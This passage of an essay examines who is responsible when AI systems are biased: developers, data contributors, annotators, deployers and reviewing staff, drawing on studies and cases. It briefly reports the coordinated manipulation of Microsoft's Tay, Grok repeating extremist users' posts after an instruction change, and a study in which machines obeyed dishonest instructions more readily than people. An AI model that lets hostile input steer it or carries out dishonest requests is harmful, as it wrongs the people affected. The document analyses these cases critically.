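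The developer of a general-purpose model has a better excuse, because it can't test every use in advance. The same model may write poems, check computer code and rank job applicants. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts that researchers still know little about how development decisions affect fairness in a particular setting. It recommends that developers fund research on this and disclose whom they supply their models to, or at least give outside researchers enough information to study it. It also recommends that deployers, who are closer to the people affected, run their own rigorous tests.

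The excuse is weaker for popular uses such as hiring, which a developer can easily anticipate. Large developers already test for some kinds of bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* describes a test of whether the model gives more stereotyped answers to a user with a name like Ashley than to one with a name like Brian. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because an earlier model often gave biased answers to them. But the test measures how the model treats the person using it, and a job applicant is usually someone the model is judging for an employer. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic lists tests of political bias, social bias in answering questions, and election integrity. Neither company lists a hiring test in its section on bias, though both may run tests that they don't publish.

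### Agency laundering and moral outsourcing

A company can also avoid responsibility by making it hard for anyone to ask what it did. Rubel and colleagues call one way of doing this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal cash with the income of a legitimate business. In their simplest example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. The chair picks a committee of people who already want to abolish the subject, gives them the decision, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

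They argue that Facebook did something similar. In 2017 ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target people whose profiles included the phrase "Jew hater". When this audience was too small, the system suggested other categories to add. The table shows how the two cases fit the five conditions for agency laundering.

| Condition | Department chair | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| The party is morally responsible for some area | Is in charge of the curriculum | Is in charge of its advertising platform |
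| It gives someone or something else a causal role there | Appoints a committee | Lets algorithms create and suggest audiences |
| It implies that this other party or process is neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable | Implies that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly | Implies that the suggested audiences are appropriate |
| This obscures its own causal role | The committee appears to have made the decision | The algorithms appear to be what needs investigating |
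| It therefore fails to account properly for what happens | Never explains the plan to abolish the subject | Never explains why it supervised the system so little |

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues think this was true, but that Facebook still owed an explanation for saving money by running its advertising with so little human oversight. It is less clear that Facebook met the fourth condition. Everyone knew it had built the advertising system, and Sandberg did not deny it, so Facebook may have given a poor explanation without hiding its role.

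Agency laundering is a separate wrong from causing the bias. A developer that openly explains its careless decisions is to blame for them, but it is not laundering its agency. Even after taking every reasonable precaution, a developer could still launder its agency if it answered every question by saying that the algorithm decided.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined a broader term, moral outsourcing, for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something outside oneself, often an algorithm. One of Chowdhury's examples is people's anger at machines for taking jobs, even though companies decided to install them. A journalist who writes that "a sexist algorithm rejected thousands of women" may be outsourcing responsibility but is not laundering it, because the journalist was never responsible for the algorithm. A developer that said the same thing to avoid explaining its design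 choices would be doing both.

### The company and its employees

Saying that the developer is responsible does not settle which of its employees, if any, are to blame. Maas points out that "the developer" can mean a single programmer, a team or the whole company, and that it includes the managers who set a system's aims as well as the programmers who write it. In Hart's story, a court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, while the captain's employer pays for the losses. Blame and liability can likewise fall on different parties within a company.

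Suppose an analyst at the company selling the hiring screen notices that 10,000 women are missing and reports it. A product manager reads the report but delays the fix for six months to avoid upsetting a large customer. The manager is to blame for the harm done during those months. The analyst did what we would normally expect, though some would say the analyst should have gone to a director or regulator when nothing changed. The engineer who trained the screen may never have heard about the problem. The company owes the women compensation in any case, because they should not have to find out which employee was at fault.

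Sometimes no employee has done anything clearly wrong, perhaps because each team did its own job well but the company never asked anyone to check for bias. Rubel and colleagues argue that a company's responsibility does not reduce to that of any individual developer, so it can't excuse itself by showing that none of its staff meant to discriminate. People who doubt that a company can itself deserve blame could instead blame its directors, who had the power to make somebody responsible for checking, as a junior engineer usually did not. Blaming that engineer could even be a form of agency laundering, since a company can shift blame onto a person as well as onto a machine.

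### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic messages on X, a social network that Musk also owns. It praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). xAI had recently changed its instructions to Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

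xAI apologised on 12 July. Its statement, which *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* quotes, blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours. The company said that the update was separate from Grok's underlying language model, and that old code had made the chatbot susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. It also cited its own instructions. According to press coverage republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, an "unintended action" had led to Grok being told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

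xAI's explanation was fuller than Facebook's because it named the company's own code and instructions as causes. But calling the action "unintended" only answers the charge that somebody meant Grok to praise Hitler. It doesn't explain how the instructions got through without anyone noticing the risk, or why it took 16 hours to withdraw the update. xAI could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, since Microsoft's chatbot Tay had picked up abusive language from social media users in 2016.

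Musk gave a different explanation on the day of the apology. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that several hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the language model was not the cause, although both may be partly true, since the instructions could have triggered a tendency the model had learned in training. Which part failed makes little difference to xAI's blame, because xAI both built the model and wrote the instructions, but it matters more for prevention. A company can delete a bad instruction in minutes, but if the problem lies in the model, another instruction could trigger it again.

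Users' posts contributed to what Grok wrote, and people who post extremist messages are to blame for posting them. But xAI connected Grok to those posts and ran the code that led it to imitate them.

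## The people whose data trained the system

Most people whose data trains an AI system never posted anything like the extremist messages that Grok imitated, and many don't know they contributed. The table compares five kinds of data contributor.

| Data contributor | Control over what the system learns | Knowledge of how developers will use the data | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose records a developer collected, such as the patients behind the hospital score | Almost none | Usually none | Perhaps to record-keeping, but rarely to training |
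| Authors of text that a developer copied from the web | Only over their own words | None for older text, some for recent text | Usually nobody asked them |
| Decision-makers whose past choices became labels, such as hiring managers | Only over their own decisions | Usually none when they made the decisions | Usually nobody asked them |
| Paid annotators, who label examples or compare a model's answers | Over each label, within the company's instructions | They know they are training something, but often not what it is for | Yes, in return for pay |
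| People who feed a system harmful material on purpose | Sometimes a great deal | They know what they are trying to do | They volunteer |

Consent isn't itself a condition for blame, but people who agree to a particular use of their data know about it and could have refused. The patients whose data trained the hospital score had no chance to refuse.

Refusing to supply their records wouldn't clearly have been better, either. A system can treat a group badly because its members are missing from the data, and in the example of the deaf women, the test data included only four people like them. If patients were to blame both for supplying records that reflect unequal care and for withholding them, they could not avoid blame.

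### Tracing bias to particular documents

Researchers can measure how much a single document adds to a system's bias. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) did this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "physics" is close to "chemistry". Embeddings also pick up stereotypes, such as a closer link between science and men than between science and women.

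The researchers used about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an embedding on all the articles.
2. Measure its bias, *B*. Take eight science words, such as "physics", and eight arts words, such as "poetry". For each one, calculate its average similarity to male words such as "he", and subtract its average similarity to female words such as "she". *B* is the average result for the science words minus the average for the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of all 16 results. If *B* is above zero, the embedding links science with men more than it does the arts.
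3. Define an article's contribution as *B*(all articles) − *B*(all articles except this one).
4. Estimate this contribution without training 1.4 million new embeddings. The embedding is based on a table of how often words occur near each other, so the researchers subtract the article's counts from the table and estimate how far each test word would move. To make this fast, they hold the model's other numbers fixed, which lets them deal with each word separately.
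5. Check the estimates by removing the articles with the largest contributions, training new embeddings and measuring the bias again.

The estimates were very accurate. *B* started at 1.14, and removing the right 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the bias. The same articles also affected the bias of embeddings made by another method, word2vec. Removing the 10,000 that added most to the bias, less than 1% of the total, cut word2vec's score from 1.35 to 0.11. In a second collection, about 29,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, removing only ten reduced the bias by 40%. Removing articles at random rarely had a significant effect.

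A typical article, however, contributed almost nothing. Even the one that added most to the bias in the *New York Times* accounted for only about 0.4% of it. That article was an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand, and there was nothing sexist about its subject. Another influential article listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An events guide for Long Island also increased the bias, although it advertised an astronomy evening run by a women's science group.

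Astronomy comes up so often because it was the rarest of the science words in the test, and a few articles can change a rare word's embedding a lot. An article's influence therefore depends partly on which words the researchers tested. That influence also doesn't show that the writer did anything wrong. Whoever wrote Strand's obituary described a real scientist's career. An editor who never commissioned obituaries of women scientists might deserve criticism for neglecting those women, but that neglect would have been wrong even if nobody had ever trained an embedding.

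### Tracing what language models write

Language models learn from far more text than these embeddings did, and tracing their outputs is harder. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents used to train an open language model. The tool finds passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word, usually within five seconds. Users can open the documents to see where a phrase appeared.

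Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model could have learned the same phrase from other pages, or the same idea from pages that worded it differently. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgments. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The last figure is unsurprising because a decision may be only a few words long, but it means that word matching reveals little about why a model decided as it did.

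Other researchers compare a model with its training data as a whole. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled six training datasets for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) and found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. They also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

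As Ceron and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' views. The four datasets used in the earlier stages of training also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model might match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Even if the researchers had proved causation, they would have traced the models' views to a huge collection of documents, not to any particular author.

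The most direct test is to remove some of the data and train the model again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A model trained on all of them gave harmful answers to a range of other questions about 45% of the time. The researchers estimated how much each example contributed to this behaviour, then retrained the model without some of the examples.

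| Examples used for training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All | about 45% |
| All except a random 20% | about 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

A random 5% of the examples made the model about as harmful as the full set did. Most of the examples could therefore have been left out with little change in the harm. The most influential examples also varied from model to model, so a text's influence depends on the model as well as on what its author wrote.

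The study was about bad advice, and its dataset was tiny compared with the text used to train a whole language model, so we may not learn much from it about social bias. Methods for tracing a model's decisions to its training data are also still developing. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes a new method, arguing that existing ones can't explain how training data shapes the decisions a model learns to make.

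Developers can reduce bias in their data without tracing every output. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find mentions of social groups in web text and classify the language about them as positive or negative. Developers can use such a method before training, but someone who wrote one web page can't do anything similar, which is a reason to give developers the forward-looking responsibility.

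### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

If thousands of similar pages taught a model a stereotype, each author could say that the model would have been just as biased without their page. An example by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that this is not always a good excuse. As *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) describes it, a thousand people each press a button that sends an imperceptible electric shock to every one of a thousand victims. Together, the shocks cause the victims eight hours of agony. Parfit called these people the harmless torturers, because none of them makes a difference that any victim can feel. Yet he thought that each acts just as wrongly as someone who gives all thousand shocks to a single victim.

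The example can support an argument against data contributors:

1. A biased system can do serious harm, and many people's texts together made it biased.
2. It can be wrong to contribute to a serious harm even if one's own contribution makes no noticeable difference.
3. So the authors of those texts acted wrongly.

One reply rejects the second premise. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, discusses the "inefficacy argument" that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to avoid the act. But this would mean that the victims' pain gives the harmless torturers no reason to leave their buttons alone, which is very hard to believe. Julia Nefsky calls the difficulty of explaining such cases the problem of collective harm. She proposes that people can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem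 of collective impact*, argues that this solution doesn't meet Nefsky's own standards.

Parfit originally explained what the torturers do wrong by appealing to the suffering they cause together. In a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew this explanation and argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does.

McMahan also looks at what each person does, using a version of the example where victims can barely feel each shock. Suppose a thousand people each give such a shock to a thousand victims, but no victim is shocked by more than one person. They cause as much pain in total as the harmless torturers, but a million people each feel a slight annoyance and nobody is in agony. What they do seems much less wrong. McMahan concludes that the harmless torturers act so badly because each knowingly and intentionally adds to somebody's terrible suffering, and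 that it doesn't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other torturers or from insect bites.

If this is right, the second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow for people who had no idea they were contributing to harm. Suppose someone secretly wires a thousand doorbells so that each gives a prisoner a tiny shock. The visitors who ring the bells together cause the prisoner agony, but only the person who did the wiring is to blame. Journalists who wrote for the *New York Times* in 1990 are like the visitors, because they could not have expected a company to train a hiring tool on their articles.

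Parfit likewise ties blame to what people had reason to believe when they acted. Hitler's parents did something with terrible consequences when they had a child, but they could not have known this, so they are not to blame. Parfit adds that if every member of a group is blameless, the group can't deserve blame either. On this view, a group of blameless authors is not to blame, however large it is.

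People who write online today have less of an excuse, since they can expect companies to train AI systems on public text. This gives people who post racist jokes another reason to stop, although the insult to those they mock was already reason enough. But journalists needn't stop writing obituaries of male astronomers. Unlike the torturers' buttons, which only cause pain, an accurate obituary is worth publishing, and it adds very little to any system's bias.

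### Biases people don't know they have

Hiring managers whose decisions become training data differ from the obituary writer because their decisions may have been unfair to begin with. Suppose Ruth spent ten years choosing engineers for a company. She favoured men but sincerely believed that she treated everyone equally. Psychologists call this implicit bias, a bias that affects people's judgments without their fully realising it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like Ruth is to blame.

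Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly argue that how much a person is to blame for acting on a hidden bias depends partly on what information was available to her. Imagine two hiring managers with the same hidden bias, neither of whom has heard of implicit bias. One worked before psychologists had studied it. The other works today, when the research is widely known and there are simple precautions, such as removing names from CVs. The second manager is more to blame, because someone who makes hiring decisions today should know about the risk.

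Manuel Vargas emphasises ability as well as knowledge. He argues that people's capacity to recognise and act on moral reasons depends partly on their surroundings, which he calls their "moral ecology". If Ruth had to judge 200 CVs in an afternoon without written criteria, she was less able to correct for her bias than a manager with clear criteria and plenty of time. This would make her less blameworthy, but also give her employer a reason to improve how it hires.

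Elinor Mason argues that people should take responsibility for their biases even when they aren't to blame in the ordinary sense. On this view, if Ruth finds out that she has been rejecting good female candidates, it would be disrespectful for her to tell them that the bias was not really hers. She should accept that she wronged them and try to put it right. This resembles the proposal that hospitals should voluntarily take responsibility for a diagnostic tool's mistakes, but the case for taking responsibility seems stronger here because the unfair judgments were Ruth's own.

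### When a manager's decisions train a hiring tool

Now suppose Ruth unfairly rejected 40 women, and the company later trained a hiring tool on her decisions. The tool learned the same preference and has unfairly rejected 4,000 more. Ruth's decisions are one cause of the later rejections, but that alone does not make her blameworthy for them. She had no reason at the time to think a machine would copy her. The company chose to treat her decisions as correct answers, and it could have checked them first by comparing the men and women she had turned down.

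Ruth's position would be different if the company had told her about the tool in advance. She would then have been more like an experienced manager who trains new recruiters. Such a manager has a special reason to be careful, because she knows the recruiters will copy what they see. If Ruth ignored the warning, she would share the blame for the tool's decisions. The company would still be at fault if it used her decisions without checking them.

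Luck is another reason not to blame Ruth for all 4,000 rejections. Imagine a colleague, Paul, who was just as biased and rejected just as many women, but whose records the company lost when it moved offices. It would be strange to say that Ruth is to blame for a hundred times as many unfair rejections as Paul because the company lost his records. Her case differs from that of drunk drivers, where we often blame one who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. Both drivers knowingly risked killing someone, while Ruth did not knowingly risk creating a biased hiring tool.

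Ruth may still acquire a forward-looking responsibility. If she learns that the company is using her decisions and suspects that they were unfair, she should tell somebody. If she doesn't, she is to blame for her silence, because this time she knows about the risk and can do something about it.

### Annotators who follow a company's instructions

Unlike Ruth, annotators know that a machine will learn from their decisions, but they have little say in what it learns. *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) identifies three human choices behind the examples that developers treat as correct answers: what problem to solve, which data to collect and how to label them. Annotators usually take part only in the labelling. For example, in one dataset of 32,203 images for training face detectors, one person marked the faces in each image and two others checked the result. If a dataset like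 this contained too few people with dark skin, a detector trained on it might work badly for dark-skinned people even if the annotators marked every face correctly.

Training on annotators' preferences can also make a language model more biased, even if none of the annotators is prejudiced. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small language models on about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, a person had chosen the answer that seemed more helpful or less harmful. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes about different groups. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of the statements before the training and more than 80% afterwards. These models are old and much weaker than today's chatbots, so the figures don't describe current products.

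Most of the increase came from the first stage of training, in which the models learned to imitate the chosen answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the data rewarded agreeing with the user, so the models learned to agree with users in general, even when a user stated a stereotype. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the annotators may simply have preferred agreeable answers, and it was the developer's job to check what else a model would learn from that preference.

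Annotators also have to choose from the answers they are given. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The annotators tended to pick the less toxic answer, but sometimes both options may have been bad, and we can't reasonably blame an annotator for choosing the better of the two. The first stage of training taught the models to imitate all the chosen answers, including those rated toxic.

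An annotator who ignores the instructions and gives low ratings to every answer in a dialect they despise is to blame for those ratings and for some of what the model learns from them. If annotators rate these answers low because the company told them to prefer "professional" English, the company deserves most of the blame. Annotators should refuse an openly racist instruction, but one who can't afford to lose the job may deserve less blame for following it.

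### Tay and deliberate corruption

Some people set out to make a system behave badly. The best-known example is the attack on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and expected it to improve by talking to them. Within 24 hours, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and Tay was posting what the company called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

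The attackers are much easier to blame than other data contributors because they acted knowingly and deliberately. They also most resemble the harmless torturers. One person's messages may have made little difference to Tay, but each attacker knowingly added to the abuse. If McMahan is right that collaboration doesn't matter, a user who saw what was happening and joined in alone acted just as wrongly as someone who helped plan the attack. A user who typed something rude out of curiosity, without knowing that Tay might repeat it to others, is less to blame.

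Microsoft wrote that it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". That admits the company's own oversight but doesn't excuse the attackers. A security guard who forgets to lock a door shares the blame for a burglary, but the burglar is no less guilty.

How much blame Microsoft deserves depends on how easily it could have prevented the attack. It had built filters, tested Tay under a variety of conditions and studied how different groups of users reacted to it. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by about 40 million people in China. These precautions show that Microsoft cared about the risk, but also that it knew people might try to abuse Tay. Microsoft admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't explain what the vulnerability was, so outsiders can't judge from its statement whether a competent test would have found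 it.

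## The organisations and individuals who use the system

Tay's attackers were users as well as data contributors, but most users don't want a system to misbehave. They want help with something they would otherwise do themselves, such as choosing whom to interview. If the system turns out to be biased, they can say that they didn't build it and didn't know about the problem. The strength of this excuse depends partly on the kind of user.

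### Three kinds of user

Suppose a housing association buys a program that ranks applicants for its flats. The association is the deployer. Its lettings officer, who reads the ranking and offers someone a flat, is an employee acting on the output. Nadia, who has one flat to let, pastes five applications into a chatbot and asks which tenant to choose. She is a private user because she isn't acting for an organisation.

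| | Housing association | Lettings officer | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of system | Chose this program over others, or over none | Usually had no say | Chose the chatbot and wrote the question |
| Local knowledge | Knows who applies and who has struggled to get a flat before | Knows the details of each application | Knows her flat and five applicants |
| Power to refuse its advice | Can change how staff use the program, or drop it | Can override it if managers allow this | Can ignore it at no cost |
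| Means of finding bias | Has years of records and staff to study them | Sees one ranking at a time | Can change the names and ask again |

Each row gives a reason to hold users responsible. The association could have bought a different program. It may also know things the developer doesn't. For example, it may know that most large families who apply in this town are Somali, so a penalty for large households would fall mainly on them. The officer is often the last person who could stop an unfair decision.

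The association has the most control and the best access to evidence, so it is to blame if it never checks the rankings. It also has a forward-looking responsibility to keep checking them. The officer is to blame for ignoring a warning sign that a competent officer would notice, such as a low score for an applicant who meets every criterion. Nadia can't say that an employer told her to follow the chatbot, but nobody would expect her to run statistical tests before letting a flat.

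### Responsibility without control over the design

Thoma raises the objection that holding users responsible seems unfair if they had no control over the design and the system's choices can be justified only from the perspective of a high-level agent. One of her examples is an automated centre that sends out rescue teams. It can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma thinks this is reasonable. But a designer settling a hundred such cases at once would take the gamble every time, because it would save 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer. In any single emergency, though, the gamble has a 50% chance of saving nobody, and the local coordinator may then have to answer for a decision they would not have made.

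Thoma adds that users are often closer to the harm than designers are. They may see it happen and have to live with the memory, so they may feel responsible for something they could not control.

Biased systems don't always fit both parts of the objection. Often a bias has no justification from any perspective, as when a hiring screen copies the prejudices of past managers, although a developer might justify a program that is less accurate for a minority from the high-level perspective, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Users' lack of control over the design is much more common, but people can control whether they use something without controlling how it was made. A restaurant that serves bad fish didn't catch it, but it chose the supplier and could have smelled the fish. The objection is therefore weak for the housing association, and much stronger for an officer whose managers require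 the program and allow five minutes for each application.

Giving users more settings would answer part of the objection. Thoma accepts that if users could adjust a system to match their own moral views, they should bear most of the responsibility for its choices. If the association can decide how much household size counts, it is responsible for the weight it chooses. But nobody provides a setting for a bias they haven't noticed, and a prejudiced user could use the settings to make a fair program unfair. Thoma also cites the worry that every owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting, although all of them would be better off if everyone chose a considerate one. Similarly, if each landlord chose the most cautious setting, the same few applicants might be unable to rent anywhere.

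A right to override the system seems more promising, since someone who is free to reject a recommendation seems responsible for accepting it. But overseers may formally have this right and still be unable to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for making the right usable. Overseers need to know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases where the system was wrong. They need information about the system's confidence and limits when they make each decision. Overriding it must not damage their careers, as it might if managers judge staff by how many cases they finish.

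A similar condition appears in the debate about self-driving cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider making the person in the car responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. Ordinary cars in Germany had about one accident involving injury every 1.46 million kilometres, and self-driving cars should have fewer. Hardly anyone could stay alert for something so rare. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it is wrong to blame people for failing to step in if they have no real chance to do so. They regard such blame as a form of defamation, because the state would be falsely telling the public that someone caused a death through carelessness.

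The lettings officer has more time to act than someone in a car that is about to crash, but faces the same obstacle as Mrs Smith's social worker, who could not detect the bias by reading only one summary.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people often blame the person operating it, even when that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

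One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on it. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response when a plane is losing lift, and the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane then tilted so steeply that its computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

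American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish says that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because it can result from the way a system is set up. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane crashes after that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

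The operator may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle, and video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. But the software had also failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Even if the driver was careless, it would be a mistake for investigators to stop looking for other causes.

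Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses, its technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

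When research exposes bias, the blame may fall on the system rather than on the people who use it. Newspapers reporting on the hospital score wrote about the algorithm and the company that sold it, not about individual doctors. But bias usually comes to light slowly, and most people who suffer from it never become part of a study. If Mrs Smith's family complains about her lost hours of care, they will find a social worker's name on the assessment. The council may review that social worker's judgment, find that the assessment left out some of Mrs Smith's needs, and recommend more training, while the summarising tool could go on leaving out the same things for everyone else.

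### Whether human review corrects bias

Organisations often defend their use of AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects job applicants. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so participants who were paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

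Participants first chose without advice and then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written these to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on how real language models ranked similar CVs, or on the reverse of that ranking. The table shows how often participants chose both white candidates, estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

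| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates about 75% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only a little. Even some who called the recommendations poor followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, this group was about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white candidates than when the AI gave no advice.

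Having participants take an implicit association test first seemed to help. The test measures how quickly people link a racial group with an idea such as high status. Participants who began with it chose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes about 13% more often. But the differences between individual conditions were not statistically significant, so this result needs confirming.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) indicates that even if people can recognise bias in an AI system, their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it out. But the experiment gave participants little chance to recognise bias, because each saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and one set can't reveal a pattern. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so accepting the AI's advice must have seemed a harmless way to break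 a tie. The experiment is good evidence that biased advice leads to biased decisions, but it doesn't show that the people who followed the advice were to blame.

Some participants in an earlier European experiment had a clearer warning. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. From each of 12 pairs of real people, participants chose one to hire for a simple arithmetic task or to lend money to. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those using the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

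The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. They often rejected both programs' advice, choosing a candidate only about 55% of the time even when the program rated that person two grades higher. But the advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair program, and with the discriminatory program they favoured men.

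The participants' own preferences also influenced their choices as strongly with AI as without it. The researchers later interviewed some of the participants, who said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a program. An employer that counts on its staff to correct a biased program may therefore be relying on people who don't think this is their job. Staff who know that a program discriminates still share the blame if they follow it without good reason.

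Explanations didn't solve the problem in this experiment, even though participants could see how much gender and nationality had raised or lowered each candidate's grade. Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer.

Overriding an AI system can also introduce bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Other studies found that judges often overrode such tools. The review links these overrides to longer sentences for Black offenders, which may reflect the judges' own bias. But it also cites evidence that some judges make better decisions than the tools.

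The most encouraging evidence comes from a real recruitment service. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list. Recruiters searching alone treated men and women more equally than the AI's list did. Recruiters who looked at the list first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest results.

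The recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how hard they thought a vacancy would be to fill, so the difference might partly reflect the kinds of jobs involved. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and genders, and its recruiters had to look for people the AI had missed. Participants in the American experiment saw the names and only had to choose among five CVs. These differences, all under the deployer's control, may help explain why Jobindex's results were so much better. A deployer that wants human review to work probably has to design it carefully and then measure whether it works.

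### Delegation and dishonesty

Some users don't want to be fair, and an AI system may make it easier for them to get what they want without asking for it openly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People sought more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out and could instead choose the examples a machine learned from or set it a broad goal. This was true whether or not they had a choice about delegating the task.

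People who gave instructions in ordinary language didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to obey a completely dishonest instruction. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

The study was about cheating for money, so it doesn't show that delegation makes anyone more prejudiced. People who cheat know what they want and profit from it, but many people who get biased results from an AI system neither want those results nor benefit from them. The study also doesn't explain why participants in the hiring experiments followed biased advice, since they were receiving recommendations, not giving instructions.

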